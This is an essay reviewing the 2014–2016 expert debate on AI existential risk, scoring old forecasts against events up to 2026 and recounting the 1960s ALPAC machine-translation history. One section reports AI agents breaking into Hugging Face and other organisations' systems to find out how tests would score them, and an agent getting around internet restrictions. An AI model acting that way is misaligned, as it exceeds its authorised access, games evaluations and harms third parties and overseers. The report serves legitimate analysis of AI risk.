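Musk's deleted comment with the five-year figure was a response to *The Myth of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier that Edge published in November 2014. Lanier objected to treating AI as a creature. His main example was machine translation, which works by reusing enormous numbers of phrases that human translators have produced. He argued that people who imagine an artificial mind doing the work forget the translators, so nobody thinks of paying them. He thought the myth of the thinking machine was already depriving people of their living, regardless of what machines might do later.

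Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in the magazine *Aeon* in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. He considered the fear of them a preoccupation of the rich world that distracted people from real evils. The same year Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The New York Times* that the people speaking most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, who were less exposed to the harm that AI was already doing. She pointed to software that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. An investigation had found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones.

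Others named different dangers. Gill Pratt, who managed robotics research at the US defence agency DARPA, said that people should be more afraid of smartphones and those who can access them, according to The Robot Report. Ng's worst case was mass unemployment, according to InformationWeek's report from a San Francisco conference, *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Two years later he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious problem of lost jobs.

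Crawford's evidence that AI was already hurting people is good, but neither she nor the others measured whether the warnings made anyone pay less attention to that harm. Hawking's article and the research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter had also covered nearer problems. The warnings probably drew some attention away, since journalists have limited space and legislators have limited time. But it would be odd to call a danger that could kill everyone a distraction if it were real. The charge of distraction therefore depends on one of the other replies, either that AGI is very distant or, as Floridi thought, that it will almost certainly never exist.

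### What the profession said collectively

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's American professional society, examined these fears years before the 2014 warnings. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel that he chaired with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng. They discussed the subject for several months by email and telephone, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. The AI researchers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of altering genes. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed the difference between the two meetings. The biologists had met around the time of a moratorium on experiments that had just become possible, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress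 somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The second doubt bears on the warnings as well as the forecasts. The panel suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. It also saw value in research on verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman's report is an interim summary that contains no vote and doesn't explain why the panel felt comfortable, so it is useful mainly as a record of opinion.

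Selman wrote in his slides that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their opinion since the panel, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. According to him, more of them now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had no consensus on what to do about it. He gave no figures, and the AI Impacts surveys began only in 2016, so they can't show whether he was right about these years.

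Horvitz returned to the subject in January 2015 with Tom Dietterich, who had also sat on the panel and was now AAAI's president. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, responded to the "luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity, and in October the two published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*. In it they asked computer scientists to keep investigating every way in which people might lose control of machines, even if the risk seemed very small and distant. They considered five other risks more important:

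- programming errors in AI software
- attacks by criminals and other adversaries
- systems that follow an instruction too literally
- accidents when control passes between a machine and a person
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Their example of the third was a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because someone told it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They noted that many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence follow the same pattern. They also pointed out that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets wouldn't have to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous. They thus distinguished less sharply between present and distant risks than Floridi or Ng did, and in their view the airport problem was a small version of Bostrom's.

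The most dismissive collective statement was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project based at Stanford University. Its 17 authors, including Brooks, considered how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, excluding military uses. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. They were more worried that fear and suspicion might slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder efforts to make it safe.

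These findings are forecasts about the period up to 2030, and Hawking said nothing that contradicts them. Russell agreed, in an email quoted on the website Gotcha!, that there was no imminent threat. But he objected to the panel's statement that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". If this means that no machine could ever surpass people, it would refute the warnings completely. Russell read it that way and complained that the panel offered no argument or evidence for it. But the sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", so the panel may have meant only the robots of science fiction. In either case, the panel should have explained such a large claim more fully.

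The AI100 and AAAI reports are also not fully independent of each other. Five of the 17 AI100 authors had been on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the AI100 study, including Horvitz. The profession's official replies therefore came partly from one small group of people, as did the best-known warnings.

Many researchers fit neither camp. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter of January 2015, including Dietterich, Horvitz and LeCun. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, answered another writer's list of sceptics with a list of prominent AI researchers who had expressed strong concern. Neither list shows how many researchers held each view. The post questioned whether the two sides were very far apart in practice. It said that neither wanted anyone to panic, and that the sceptics could accept having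 a few people work on the problem, which was what the worried researchers wanted.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

On 20 September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had served on both panels, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and he offered a survey of his own.

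According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question questionnaire in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for significant contributions, usually spanning at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
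| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him combine the last two rows and present 92.5% of the Fellows as unworried.

Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, protested that Etzioni had completely misconstrued that answer. The questionnaire had not mentioned a threat, and they argued that someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can still worry about it, just as people worry about the effects of climate change later in the century. Counting those who answered "more than 25 years", three-quarters of the Fellows expected superintelligence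 at some point, so Etzioni's headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

They also argued that the poll was consistent with the surveys Etzioni was attacking. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI. Superintelligence is harder, so one would expect most of the Fellows to choose a date at least that distant. Bostrom himself thought the survey dates gave too little weight to late arrival. Etzioni also didn't ask for probabilities, so a Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance.

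Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic, but their evidence of widespread worry was thin. They reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 people in that group had answered, and a "bad" outcome may fall far short of extinction. Etzioni's sample was nearly three times as large, and if the quarter who said "never" were correct, the warnings would be groundless. Dafoe and Russell answered such confidence with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

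On 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but still held that claims about risk should rest on data. He also told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI "in the 50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame", which corresponds to the answer "more than 25 years" in his questionnaire for Fellows.

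## How the statements of 2014 compare with events up to 2026

Ten years after Etzioni's poll of the AAAI Fellows, several forecasts from both sides have passed their deadlines. A fair test of a dated forecast is whether the event happened by the deadline, given what the speaker's words most naturally meant at the time. A forecast that gives a probability needs a more lenient test, because unlikely events usually don't happen. The only test for the undated warnings of Hawking and others is whether later events resemble what they described.

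### Musk's five to ten years

In a deleted comment from November 2014, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or "10 years at most", which gives deadlines of November 2019 and November 2024. He had excluded narrow AI, so the natural test is whether, by those dates, a fairly general AI system had caused, or nearly caused, large-scale harm that its makers couldn't stop.

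By November 2024, no AI system had escaped its developer and done serious damage. In November 2019 OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. Five years later, ChatGPT and its rivals could hold a conversation and write software, and criminals were using AI for fraud. In the LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a later visitor wrote, "The prediction was wrong, happily!" Another replied that the ten years were not yet up, but they ended in November 2024.

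A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, but this does not fulfil Musk's forecast, because he had ruled out narrow AI. He could still say that he predicted only a risk, which can be real even if nothing happens. No event could refute such a statement, however, so it is of little use as a forecast. Musk has since chosen a later date. According to the same thread, he said he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029.

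### A 10% chance that did not come off

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. Its failure to arrive is very weak evidence about whether they were right. If one expert had said 10% and another 1%, the first would have expected this outcome with 90% probability and the second with 99%, so it favours the second by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It counts much more heavily against an expert who had said 90%, favouring the 10% forecast over that one by 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1.

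A forecaster who repeatedly gives a 10% chance to events that never happen eventually loses credibility. If n independent events each have a 10% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. Legg's forecast of a 10% chance by 2018 and the survey groups' forecasts of a 10% chance by dates between 2020 and 2024 can't be combined this way, because they all concern the same event.

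Some enthusiasts were less careful with their predictions. One participant in the LessWrong thread recalled that Yudkowsky gave 2005 to 2020 as a conservative range for the singularity in 2002. The singularity did not happen in that period, and the developer who hoped for better-than-human performance by 2018 did not achieve it by then.

| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
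| Yudkowsky, 2002 | The singularity | 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2014 | Risk of something seriously dangerous | 2019, or 2024 at most | Wrong on the natural reading |
| Jordan, 2014 | A "big-data winter" | 2016–2019 | Wrong: money for data analysis kept growing |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | No superintelligence within ten years (all 80 who answered) | March 2026 | Right |
| Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
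| Kurzweil, late 1990s | Machines match people | 2029 | Open |
| AI100 panel, 2016 | No imminent threat to humankind | 2030 | Holding so far |
| Brooks, 2014 | At best, AI with the intentionality of a lizard | 2044 | Open, and hard to test |

### What the sceptics said machines could not do

Few sceptics predicted when machines would understand language, but Brooks, Ng and Jordan all used examples involving language or common sense to argue that general ability was far away. Most of those examples were soon outdated.

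Selman's sentence about the table made of Styrofoam is a Winograd schema, a sentence in which only knowledge of the world reveals what a pronoun refers to. The 2022 paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that several programs were scoring above 90% on the standard set of these sentences by 2019. Two of its authors, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, are persistent critics of neural networks. Current AI assistants can also answer Jordan's question about what would happen if someone sat on the object in a photograph.

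These programs are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, sixteen months after Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas. A transformer still learns its connection strengths from examples by backpropagation. The critics described the machines of 2014 accurately but underestimated how far the same general approach could go. It has not reached the goal that Marcus compared to the moon, but it has gone much further than he led his readers to expect.

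### Brooks marks his own predictions

Brooks has made his predictions easier to check than anyone else in this dispute. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

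Brooks's strongest predictions are about robots. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and none did. He also expected no robot before 2028 that could help old people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed. In his mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he called this second prediction correct eighteen months early because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. The update left 19 predictions open, all for 2030 or later.

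A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right, since it comes true even if the thing never happens. Brooks also decides what counts as fulfilling his predictions. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's sister company, has offered the public something very like that in San Francisco since 2024. Most passengers would say that the service exists, but Brooks still treats the prediction as open because Waymo's remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. The cars do rely on this help. During a power cut in December 2025, they blocked junctions across the city while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

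Brooks answered "No and yes" to his own question of whether he had seen LLMs coming. He had predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and he counts LLMs as that thing. But he also describes LLMs as built on deep networks, so they look more like a success for deep learning than a replacement for it. He marked himself down for predicting that a conversational program able to keep track of long-term context would be widely available by 2025. He thinks LLMs are fluent but still lack the memory for this.

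### What AI could do by late 2026

METR measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people. A system's 50% time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR gives each system many software tasks and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

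where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so if β is 1 the 80% horizon is only a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
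| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Musk's remark that progress was "close to exponential" describes the later trend quite well, although he had no such measurements in 2014. The individual figures are less certain than the trend. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to a fifth.

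METR extended the tests in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The models did badly on new tests that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by reward when a computer can check the answer, as with code and mathematics, but nobody has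 an automatic way to check whether a research idea is good.

Performance at real workplaces is weaker too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside those companies. He got about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's earlier chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers new to the problem, and someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, AI at these companies handles tasks only about a quarter to a third as long as those estimates suggest.

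Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Between March and October, their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents improved rapidly but still failed often, and people tend to quote whichever fact supports their view.

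The newest systems have the same mixture. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. An OpenAI figure in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) suggests one reason. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so its work would need a lot of checking.

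### Whether any of this is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this was a claim about how people might later see the moment, and that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) notes, and both have a lot of money at stake.

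The best evidence on their side is ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. This is close to the ability that every system of 2014 lacked, including DeepMind's Atari player. In March 2026 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Only the lower score can be fairly compared with those of other companies' models. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

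In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He asked it to find an unsolved problem in his field and write a paper on it. The model found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, without a matching rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the research design was clever, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with more analysis without cutting anything. The model had also written some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, and no human has fully checked the findings.

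These systems are not narrow in the way Watson and AlexNet were. But they still don't do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, since they fail at much of the judgement that ordinary jobs require. Huang's claim is therefore premature by the usual meaning of AGI. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature, which makes it easier for a company to announce success.

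### Agents that left their bounds

The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on the warnings than the argument over definitions does. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face on 11–13 July and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test would score them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

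At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, some as early as April. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access.

Musk wrote in 2014 that companies were trying to stop AI from "escaping into the Internet". Something similar happened about twenty months after the ten years he had allowed ran out. The event also fits Bostrom's account of why machines might do harm without hating anyone, because the agents used other people's computers to pursue a goal that people had given them. But it fits Dietterich and Horvitz's example of a self-driving car that follows an instruction too literally just as well, and that example doesn't require superintelligence.

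The events differed greatly from the 2014 scenarios, since the agents were not superintelligent and nobody permanently lost control. Human mistakes in setting up the tests also contributed. Still, the developers had to deal with a small version of the loss of control that many sceptics had thought was a problem for another century. The most worrying detail is that OpenAI took four days to identify its own agents, because Bostrom's argument depends on people noticing too late.

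### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's builders, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer believed machines cleverer than people were far away: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." His reasons were partly technical. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but held much more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital network can also share what each has learned almost at once, which people can't do.

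Yoshua Bengio changed his view in the same months, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He told the BBC, when speaking about his life's work, "You could say I feel lost." Both men had little to gain from saying this, since they were casting doubt on the value of the work that had made them famous.

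Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio but did not adopt their view. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." In September 2026 he still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has founded a company to develop an alternative, so he too has a stake in the answer. The three have much the same expertise and still disagree, which suggests that technical knowledge alone doesn't settle the question.

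Marcus is harder to classify. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Later progress has made the title look wrong. But he had taken long-term risks seriously since 2013, and in March 2023 he joined Musk, Russell, Wozniak and Bengio in signing an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He wrote that month, "Superintelligence may or may not be imminent", and added that there was plenty to worry about either way. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI.

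Brooks's views have changed the least. In January 2026 he wrote that an LLM gives something that "sounds like an answer to the question" rather than an answer. He has watched several cycles of excitement and disappointment in AI since 1976, and he said of the present one that "this time around is the craziest". He has repeatedly been right in his doubts about robots, but his doubts about LLMs have a weaker record.

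### The calls to slow down

Hawking and his co-authors asked for research in 2014, and Gates said he was not trying to slow anything down. By September 2026, some of the people building the most capable systems were asking for a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept them too, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

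A company may call for restraint because it is afraid, or because common rules would also hold back its rivals. Pauses that cost it money are better evidence that it is afraid. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. After the September incident it halted all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) rose by 77% between January and September. It also asked governments to make AI companies publish measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

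None of this was a lasting halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nine weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace, and advertised it as better than Anthropic's newest model at about a twentieth of the cost.

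## Machine translation and early neural networks: two fields that lost support in the 1960s

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". They listed seven problems, including language, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one "if a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer".

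Bolder promises followed an early success. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. It soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018). In 1960 Simon said that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years" and would match the brain's problem-solving within ten. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes these forecasts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, along with Simon's expectation that more people would become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant). Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially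 solved within a generation.

Simon's predictions had deadlines of 1970 and 1985, and neither came true in time. Haigh argues that researchers had a reason to make such claims. Early AI needed expensive computers and produced little that anyone could sell, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors, mostly military, that spectacular success was close. The researchers who had promised to translate Russian by computer were the first to lose their sponsors, before Simon and Minsky.

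### Forty-nine sentences

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer program that turned Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers had selected the 49 sentences it would translate. The results included "TNT is produced from coal" and "The price of crude oil is determined by the market." One newspaper ran the headline "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English." American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science quickly, and over the next decade the government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research.

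The programs looked up each Russian word in a stored dictionary and applied rules for endings and word order. Their developers could check every possible confusion and write a rule for it when the dictionary had 250 words, but not when it was full-sized. Many words have several meanings, and each new entry brings more possible confusions. The Russian word *luk*, for example, means both "onion" and "bow".

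The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints four programs' translations of an article on space biology, made ten years after the 1954 demonstration. Two of the programs printed "onion/bow" in a list of seeds and left the reader to choose. One of those two, which the Air Force used, also translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A version of Georgetown's own system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The translations in the 1954 demonstration had read much better because the researchers had chosen the sentences.

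In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation at MIT, explained why larger dictionaries would not help. In a story about a child looking for his toy box, he wrote, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program would need to know the usual sizes of things and countless similar facts, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply them all. (Selman's sentence about the Styrofoam table makes the same point.) Victor Yngve, also of MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had hit a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. He still expected to get past the barrier some day, but he would not guess when.

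### How ALPAC compared machines with translators

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were paying for machine translation research, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to continue. In April 1964 the academy's president set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

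ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. It found that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected version cost more than ordinary human translation and took slightly longer.

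The Air Force was already running such a service, in which a computer translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and people corrected the result. ALPAC compared it with the alternatives:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer, corrected by people | $36 | 109 days on average | Fair |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | – | Good |
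| Outside contractors | $33 | About 75 days for a typical document | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages | Fair |

The last of these was a government office that sent texts to specialists who translated them at home. ALPAC's main text gives its price as $16 per 1,000 English words, but a Russian text grows by about a third when translated into English. The fair figure for comparison is therefore $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, which ALPAC used in an appendix. The Air Force's service still cost two-thirds more, at $36, even though that figure left out overheads and the price of the computer.

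The evidence that the cheaper service was also better is weaker. Seven editors ranked five documents from each source and generally preferred those from the Joint Publications Research Service. But ALPAC could not statistically rule out chance, and the lowest-ranked Air Force document was a rough human draft.

John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, ran a better test of uncorrected machine translation. He mixed sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book and had 18 students who knew no Russian rate how intelligible each one was, from 1 to 9. A 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, clearly better than the machine translations at 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Some machine sentences still scored higher than some human ones.

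Uncorrected output was cheap, at $7.63 per 1,000 words. ALPAC worked out when its low price would make up for the trouble of reading it:

saving = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of each. The machine version saves $21.60 − $7.63 = $13.97. Readers cost $10 an hour and need 0.16 hours for it instead of 0.08, so each one wastes 80 cents. With 17 readers the machine is still slightly cheaper, and with 18 it is dearer. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, so ALPAC concluded that it would lose heavily by using raw machine output.

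That conclusion rests on the assumption that every copy has a reader. ALPAC suspected that many translations had none, and its formula favours machine translation when there are few readers. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. In a separate study, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations.

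ALPAC also found little need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise what it called a "small and already economically depressed industry". It conceded that it might have judged the research differently if there had been a pressing need.

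### What ALPAC asked for and what funders did

The committee still asked the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science, and not to judge it by its contribution to practical translation. Attempts at translation had already taught linguists that ordinary sentences often have several possible grammatical structures. In the 1950s most linguists believed that these sentences had only one, until programs that listed every possible structure showed otherwise.

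ALPAC also wanted work on making human translation faster and cheaper, including by using computers as aids. Translators at a German military agency made a third fewer errors when they had a computer-made list of the technical terms in a text, and they needed on average 66% more time without it.

Before the report came out, some reviewers feared readers would take it as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well. Pierce therefore wrote an additional statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. This was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

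The fear was reasonable because, as Hutchins (1996) points out in a later analysis of the report, most funded research on computers and language was then devoted to full-scale translation. An agency that stopped paying for translation would therefore be cutting most of the wider field unless it started new programmes. Haigh writes that American funding for machine translation dried up after the report.

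It is less clear whether ALPAC caused this. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting their spending for four or five years. ALPAC's list of grants only partly supports him. The table gives the Air Force's spending by fiscal year and the NSF's own grants by calendar year, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Air Force | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
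| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54 (to June) |

The Air Force cut its spending on machine translation by more than half between 1959 and 1962, and the last listed CIA grant to Georgetown ended in March 1963. But the NSF's grants grew every year from 1961 to 1964, and in 1964 the Air Force spent more than ever. The military and intelligence sponsors, who wanted translations, had begun to waver before ALPAC met, but the NSF, the main sponsor of basic research, had not. ALPAC's report probably mattered most to the NSF, which had no other obvious reason to stop funding the work.

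Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that ALPAC had never discussed the subject with the project's members. The committee's list of witnesses includes nobody who worked at Georgetown at the time, although Paul Garvin, who had devised the linguistic rules for the 1954 demonstration, testified for his new employer. Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on machine translation. He then predicted "freely usable machine translation" within four to five years, but that did not happen.

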